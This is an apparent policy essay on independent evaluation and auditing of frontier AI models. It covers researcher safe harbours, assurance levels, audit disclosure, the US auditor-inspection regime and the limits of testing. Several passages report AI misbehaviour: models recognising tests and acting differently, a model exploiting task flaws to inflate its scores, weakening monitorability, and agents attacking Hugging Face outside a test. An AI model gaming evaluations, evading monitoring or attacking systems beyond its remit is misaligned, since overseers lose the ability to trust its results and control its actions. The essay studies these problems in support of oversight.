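Clear rules agreed in advance would help both sides. A contract could state that employees may answer an evaluator's questions in good faith, and that the company won't punish them for it. The evaluator is already bound to keep secrets, so an honest answer need not become a leak. The protection would have to cover only named evaluators and secure channels, or an employee could use it to excuse sending files to a friend. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would protect people who don't want their managers to know what they said.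 OpenAI's approved list for Apollo weakens that protection, because OpenAI knows exactly who might have talked.

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer need a different kind of protection, because many companies' terms of use forbid the probing that finds dangerous faults. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find (a legal "safe harbour"), and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical one). Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, so that a developer couldn't protect only the people it likes.

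Computer security has a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people who probe computer systems in good faith to make them safer. Companies can still sue these researchers, and a company that promises not to could withdraw that promise when it next rewrites its terms. A law could protect researchers from such lawsuits regardless of a company's terms, but it would have to define good faith carefully, because a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon from an AI model could also claim to be doing research. The law could require researchers to report serious faults privately before publishing them, and to avoid harming users or keeping their data.

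A safe harbour would let many more people test public models, including people no developer would have invited. But they would still need a developer's invitation, or a law granting them access, to examine unreleased models or training records.

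## How can regulators and citizens check analysis they cannot repeat?

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's study of how fast the company is improving its models, because the data are secret and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Readers have to judge such a study by looking at who did the work and how, and by testing whatever parts are public.

Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing the parts of an analysis that are open. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible statistical model, which predicted the results better. Fithian found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours,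 although both are tenfold increases. This work required only the test results, not access to a secret model.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. She objects to the common aim of "rebuilding trust" because more trust isn't good in itself, since people who trust a fraud are worse off than people who don't. In her account, someone is trustworthy in a particular task if they are competent, honest and reliable at it. Trust is other people's response, and they can trust too little or too much. The accusations against METR in September may have reduced trust in it without making its work any worse, and a famous consulting firm may get trust it hasn't earned.

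An evaluator can give people evidence to judge it by, but it can't make them trust it. O'Neill warned that publishing more information doesn't necessarily help, because it may only confuse readers who can't assess it. Regulators and citizens can use different kinds of evidence, so the evaluator has to suit the evidence to the reader.

A regulator with legal powers can demand the raw logs of a test, have someone repeat part of it, and take sworn statements from the people who ran it. Citizens lack these powers, but they can find out who paid the evaluator, whether it disclosed what it couldn't examine, and whether its past predictions came true.

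Predictions are especially useful because anyone can score them. One common method, the Brier score, takes the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to each event, sets *o* to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages

(p − o)²

A lower Brier score means more accurate forecasts. If an evaluator gives an 80% chance to each of ten events and eight happen, its score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for somebody who always answers 50%. METR's low-confidence view that nothing obvious will stop Anthropic's progress for 12 months is a prediction that readers can check in November 2027, even though they can't see the reasons for it. Forecasts of catastrophe can't build a track record this way because catastrophes are too rare, so an evaluator that wants one has to predict smaller things, such as which tasks the next model will manage.

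### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report that they "found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and some documents about it | Three weeks of tests found no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
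| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
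| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A reader who suspects fraud therefore needs at least AAL-3, where someone other than the company must pay the auditors. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a very suspicious reader must be satisfied, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

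The lower levels also allow what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which a finding is correct about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. An auditor may accurately report that a public chatbot is well controlled while the developer's staff use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. A model can also become riskier a week after the audit if the developer connects it to a new tool. The paper therefore recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change.

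The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon.

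By the end of 2026, audits have reached roughly AAL-2 at best. METR's work inside Anthropic has no fixed end date and includes access to internal documents and interviews with staff, but METR can't normally see the design of the models, which rules out AAL-3. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2 but cover only part of one model's training. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including AVERI, METR and Apollo, so they stand to gain from its advice that developers buy more audits. The scale is still useful because it lets readers object when an evaluator draws an AAL-3 conclusion from AAL-1 work.

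### What a report should disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of facts to publish with every evaluation. The list covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also say what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

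The researchers then scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 for full disclosure of an item, 1 for minimal disclosure and 0 for none. The reports averaged 1.25 on what they tested, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports disclosed nothing about how evaluators were chosen and paid, including every report in the sample by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, the outside evaluators whose independence readers would most want to judge. Evaluators have since been asked, under AEF-1, to disclose conflicts of interest.

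The scores measure disclosure, not quality. An evaluator that admitted that nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. A citizen can use an audit card to spot a weak report, but a complete card doesn't prove that the tests were good.

Technical details matter as much as conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the computing budget and the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and instructions that surround a model in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A report that a model "cannot" break into a network may therefore mean only that it couldn't do so within the evaluator's computing budget. OpenAI benefits if evaluators test its models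 in ways it recommends, but following this advice could also make its models look more dangerous.

### Repeat tests, accreditation and penalties

**Repeating a sample of tests** is the most direct check a regulator can make, and surprise repeat measurements were part of the package that worked in Gujarat. The second team needs the same version of the model, the same harness and the same budget, or its results may differ even if neither team made a mistake. It also needs enough attempts. If one evaluator reports 60 successes in 100 attempts and a second team gets 50 in 100, the gap isn't enough to accuse either of misreporting, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. With 1,000 attempts each, chance would almost never produce the same ten-point gap. Repeating long agent tasks that often can be expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model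 in the meantime.

**Accreditation** means checking evaluators before they start work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist certificates in fields such as biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their staff and quality controls, and people without accreditation could still do limited technical work. This would help a town council that can't tell a competent evaluator from a persuasive one. But a qualified evaluator can still do a particular audit badly. The fees and paperwork could also exclude small critics, and exams written in 2026 may test methods that are obsolete by 2028. Withdrawing accreditation, like revoking an IVO's licence, is difficult because somebody has to be able to recognise bad work.

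**Penalties for false reports** work best when they apply to factual claims. A regulator can prove that an evaluator never ran a test it described, but can hardly prove that "the risk is low" was a lie when experts disagree. A law could require the lead evaluator to sign a statement listing the tests the team ran, the model it tested and the dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research on financial auditing which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results. The developer should sign too, because an honest evaluator may unknowingly repeat a developer's false statement. If the penalties also covered honest mistakes, small evaluators might refuse to examine the most dangerous models.

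Under **confidential filing**, a regulator would receive the complete report and the public would get a shorter version. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, and the regulator could also check it against the full report on citizens' behalf. However, the government would then have another set of valuable secrets to protect on its computers. The arrangement fails if nobody at the regulator is qualified to read the reports, or if the regulator keeps quiet for political reasons, as critics feared would happen at CAISI. The regulator could partly address this by publishing each year how many reports it had read, how many summaries it had found misleading, and what it had done about them.

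A regulator can also draw conclusions from a developer's refusal to give access. In financial auditing, auditors who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AI auditors make similar "adverse inferences" when a developer withholds access without a good reason. Secrecy would then count against the developer even when the auditor can't discover what the developer is hiding.

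### How America inspects its auditors

The remaining mechanism is public inspection of the auditors themselves, which the United States has used for more than 20 years. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the firms that audit public companies and must by law publish a report on every inspection.

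Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and on brokers and dealers in securities, so the audit firms it inspects can't threaten to withhold the money. The fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, towards a budget of $362.1 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget* (2026). But the government can still reduce the board's funding, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, has to approve both the budget and the fee. The SEC cut the fee from $374.9 million the year before, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", in a statement quoted by King & Spalding (2026).

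The board inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of listed American companies. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. They record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. This doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. An AI evaluator could likewise be right that a model is safe without having run the tests to support that conclusion.

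The table shows the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
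| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and then more than doubled, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so these figures are not estimates of the deficiency rate for all audits nationwide.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation. It puts the odds that luck explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the board published no study of the causes, though it had published one the year before. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its staff. The board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025,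 but spread the dates over nine weeks in 2026. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the new board to delete findings from the drafts.

The post concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. The odds are too long for luck to explain the drop, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they picked. BDO and Grant Thornton improved as well but still had deficiencies in a third of their audits, so the inspectors hadn't stopped finding faults. The largest firms may have done better work, or they may have received special treatment. A falling deficiency rate can mean better auditors or weaker inspectors, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing how the inspectors reached their decisions.

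Firms can also cheat on inspections. Staff at KPMG obtained the board's confidential list of the audits it planned to inspect in 2016, and revised the records of some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. The firm later paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Anyone who inspects AI evaluators would have to keep the sample secret and require the evaluators to lock their records when they publish.

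The board also uses publicity as a threat. When it criticises a firm's quality controls, it normally keeps the criticism private for 12 months, then publishes it if the firm hasn't dealt with it, as it did with one firm in March 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). An AI inspector could use the same method to get weaknesses fixed without scaring away small evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that pays more than the civil service and can withdraw auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Several governments could appoint its board members, so that no single government could do what the SEC did to the PCAOB. The PCAOB expects to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, more than the number of people working on frontier AI in all the specialised nonprofits and government institutes combined, but an AI version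 would have far fewer audits to inspect. With so few audits, a deficiency rate would mean little, since one bad audit in ten would put it at 10%. The inspectors would therefore have to publish their findings on each audit, with the secrets removed.

### What the tests themselves can't show

These checks can show that an evaluator ran a test honestly and competently, but not that the test predicts how a model will behave in use.

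OpenAI researchers tested whether six models, working as coding agents, respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations from anonymised records of real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that somebody was evaluating them, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

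The researchers could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But the result goes against the usual fear that models behave better when they know somebody is watching. A test that models recognise can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are, so a regulator can't correct for this by marking down every good result.

Infobae reports that OpenAI has found each generation of its models detects tests more easily than the last, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. But models that suspect a test don't always behave differently. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, it found clear signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), but the model still answered correctly.

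Regulators could rely less on tests if people could watch agents closely in use, but that is getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

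Measuring ability has also become harder, as METR acknowledges in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Software can check whether a program works, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic scoring can also mislead. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the successes and threw out those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task.

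Even the lower figure may overstate what such models do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If time horizons carried over directly to this work, agents at least as good as GPT-5.4 should have completed well over half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy ones. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and METR chose different tasks and estimated their length differently. It also covers only how long a task agents can finish, and even a short task can do great harm.

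Independence doesn't cure any of this, because an independent evaluator has to use the same imperfect methods as everyone else. Suppose a test is wrong by *b* points for every evaluator, and each evaluator's result also varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ. If *n* evaluators repeat the test and average their results, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose evaluators share a bias (*b*) of 20 points, and each also has an independent error (σ) of 10 points. One evaluator's estimate would typically be off by about 22 points. The average of ten estimates would still be off by about 20, even if every evaluator were honest and no one with a stake in the result paid them. The evaluators would also agree closely with one another, which could persuade a regulator that they were right.

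More evaluators help only if they use different methods, or if somebody compares test results with how models behave in real use. That comparison requires the developer's records. OpenAI's researchers could find the gap between tests and real use because they had the company's logs. An outside evaluator could look for similar gaps only if the developer chose to share such records or a law required it to.

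## Could independent analysis make matters worse?

Some critics object to evaluating AI models at all, however honest and well funded the evaluators are. One group thinks AI is so dangerous that companies should stop building it until they can prove it safe. Another thinks people exaggerate the danger and that evaluators encourage the exaggeration.

### Who has to prove what

Most of the first group fear that AI could cause human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and these critics see the disagreement as a reason to stop. They argue that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company can carry on until somebody else shows a danger. *Shifting the burden of proof* objects that when evaluators find no evidence of danger, people assume the model is safe.

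These critics also think that evaluations protect nobody unless a law forbids dangerous models. They argue that testing has taken money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law, and that the tests make unregulated companies look supervised.

The usual reply is that an evaluation can work under either burden of proof, depending on how the law treats a missing or inconclusive result. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, ten of them dangerous. Evaluators correctly classify some share of the dangerous models and some share of the safe ones, and reach no verdict on the rest.

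| Rule | Share of models with a verdict | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless shown dangerous | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Release unless shown dangerous | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Hold back unless shown safe | 50% | 0 | 45 |
| Hold back unless shown safe | 90% | 0 | 9 |

Better analysis reduces the losses under either rule, so even people who want the stricter rule have a reason to pay for it. But the table assumes that evaluators can sometimes show that a model is safe, and the UK AI Security Institute says its own tests aren't designed to do that. If no test could show that a model is safe, the stricter rule would hold back every model, which is close to the ban that some of these critics want.

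In practice, Britain and the United States mostly apply the looser rule. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute can't delay a release, so the missing results gave the companies no reason to wait. The companies may not have had a free choice, though. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that no outsider knows whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

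An outside finding first blocked a model in June 2026, after somebody told the US government about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The government banned the model's export, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers within days of its release. Anthropic thought the flaw didn't justify this. *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* (Gold, 2026) quotes the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who accepted that national security requires discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process". A bad result can therefore stop a release, but companies and evaluators have no published rule for predicting which results will.

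Proposals for new laws differ on who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI asked Congress in September for compulsory rules that include "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). These would put the burden on developers if a model could not be released until it had a good result. Anthropic's draft bill leaves the burden with the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the model could soon cause a disaster, according to Baker Botts. The bill's thresholds for casualties and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested an intermediate approach, in which developers would have to pass a security review to win government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety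 review to get US government contracts*.

So the reply is right in principle but doesn't yet answer the objection. These critics should change their minds about evaluations if a law blocked the release of models that lacked a good result, and held back at least one that a developer wanted to sell. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*), but those pauses were voluntary.

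The claim that testing has displaced campaigning is harder to judge. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the June executive order rules out compulsory approval, it creates a government benchmark that a compulsory system would need. If so, testing may be making a stricter law easier to write. But each time a model is released after a worrying test result and no harm is visible, the next warning becomes easier to ignore. The policy writer Anton Leicht calls this "normalizing inaction" in *The AI Eval Political Economy*.

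### Evaluators who campaign for evaluations

Leicht supports evaluations but worries that evaluators' financial ties will weaken the political case for them. Many evaluators share donors with the groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so to an opponent, those groups seem to be campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Leicht calls the connection "political ammunition" and gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Dan Hendrycks helped draft it while also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

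Leicht made this prediction when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, long before critics attacked METR over its alleged ties to Anthropic, so it has held up well. He proposes separating the technical work from the politics. Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit companies that are less mission-driven. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the business would decide which tests to order and argue about when the law should require them.

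This would have drawbacks. Leicht acknowledges that donors have paid for tests of more distant risks that commercial customers wouldn't buy. If evaluators had to rely on income from customers, someone would have to order the tests, and CAISI's budget wouldn't pay for many. Legislators would also hear less from the people who best understand the tests' limits. Apollo publicly complained about the access OpenAI gave it, and an evaluator that avoided anything political might have kept quiet.

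A narrower separation would keep most of that advice. Evaluators could tell a legislature what access and time a valid test needs, but leave it to others to campaign for a law that forces companies to buy one. Opponents might still treat this advice as campaigning, since more access and time also mean more work for evaluators. The separation is also hard to reconcile with another of Leicht's proposals, that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. An evaluator that recommended against any release would look like a campaigner to the company. Leicht suggests that a neutral body could make the recommendation instead.

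Separating evaluation from political campaigning wouldn't be worthwhile if opponents attacked evaluators who stay out of politics just as often as those who campaign. CAISI's experience suggests they might. The director who lost the job in April had once worked for Anthropic, and a ban on campaigning wouldn't have changed that.

### False comfort

An accurate evaluation can still do harm if people think it covers more than it does. The clearest evidence comes from AI products much simpler than frontier models.

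Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal treatment, but the city's law sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adds that employers don't have to fix a disparity and can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

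Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of that data came from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose the tool in the example had also judged 25 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing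 applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit that it had marked as a failure. However, many audits did disclose unfavorable results, with over half reporting at least one ratio below 0.8.

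The city's own checks gave false comfort too. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. New York State's comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In 2024 the department said it had received no complaints under the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The comptroller's staff later found one possible reason, which was that the city's hotline misdirected 75% of their test calls.

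A second case involves Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. In 2022 it released a 25-page report of a field test by a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, in which the scanner did fairly well. According to NBC 5 Chicago, the company withheld a 52-page version showing that the scanner had missed two small handguns and detected only 58% of knives. Evolv had called the test "fully independent", but IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes documents showing that the company paid for the test, set the criteria and edited the report. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, later settled with Evolv on terms that cover what the company may claim about tests and their results.

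Evolv's case supports the need for real independence, but independence wasn't enough in London. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the kind of public institute that Esposito and Zhang want for AI, tested the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition. It found the system very accurate, but biased against Black people when it accepted weaker matches. Tony Mansfield, who presented the results to members of Parliament, believed that the police didn't use those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. The sociologist Pete Fussey said the police later made claims about "the absence of bias" that the report didn't support, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

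A good result for one system is also weak evidence about another. In December 2025 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it had only just learned of bias in a different algorithm, which police forces use to search stored images (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

None of these sources measured whether people took more risks because of an audit. Researchers could test this by asking employers or head teachers, before and after they read a product's audit, what the product can do. If their answers became more accurate, the objection would be much weaker. Meanwhile, contracts could give evaluators the right to correct a client's public claims. Outsiders exposed the exaggerations in New York and London because they could read the reports, but IPVM got Evolv's longer report only because somebody released it by mistake.

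The White House accord could create the same problem on a larger scale. The libertarian Cato Institute writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord's outside auditors will assure the public that developers are "adhering to the highest standards of care", although the accord leaves open what those auditors will be allowed to see.

### If the risks are exaggerated

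David Sacks has dismissed evaluations as "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". He was responding to a paper on scheming tests, which researchers use to look for signs that a model secretly works against people. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the paper found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, much like the 1970s studies of sign language in chimpanzees. Leicht also sees a commercial motive, because a frightening result attracts attention to the evaluator and makes the developer's model look powerful.

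People who take the risks seriously have reason to worry about this too. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that an exaggerated result draws researchers and grants away from other threats. A result can be exaggerated if, for instance, a model that seems to be scheming is only following its instructions.

Sacks has also warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow useful products, according to Hindustan Times. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a 30-day review costs a model's users $300 million in lost benefits and would catch half of the faults that could cause a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of that disaster is 1%, the review prevents $500 million of expected harm and is worth the delay. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $50 million, less than users lose by waiting. Someone who accepts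 the lower figure can oppose the review without being careless about safety.

Some opponents worry more about what a government would do with the power to review models. The James Madison Institute argues that officials who can keep a developer from earning revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that a future administration could punish a company for a model it considers "too woke". The withdrawal of Fable 5 makes this fear reasonable.

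Others fear that evaluation will protect the companies and experts already in the field. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both asking for compulsory evaluation, which adds to this concern. Evaluators could also become a closed group if only those on a short official list were allowed to examine models, and they might have little reason to report that a danger had passed.

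These objections apply more to particular rules than to analysis. An evaluator that publishes its findings but can't block a release doesn't delay anything. The Cato Institute itself welcomes outside auditors if developers can choose them and the government doesn't license them, though developers could then choose lenient ones. Anyone who thinks the risks are exaggerated should also want evaluators whose income doesn't depend on finding danger, because a reassuring result would be believable only if it came from them.

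The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face outside any staged test, so critics can no longer plausibly claim that evaluators invented the danger of agents escaping control. But Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that virtually all such incidents were discovered only afterwards, so the tests had given little warning. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

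A sceptic like Sacks should reconsider if evaluators, using proper controls, predicted specific failures that then happened in ordinary use. People who fear government power would have less reason to worry if a law defined when officials may block a model and made them publish their reasons, and if an administration obeyed that law even when it disliked the company. Ferguson's worry about a moat would be weaker if new developers and evaluators kept entering the field after the rules took effect.
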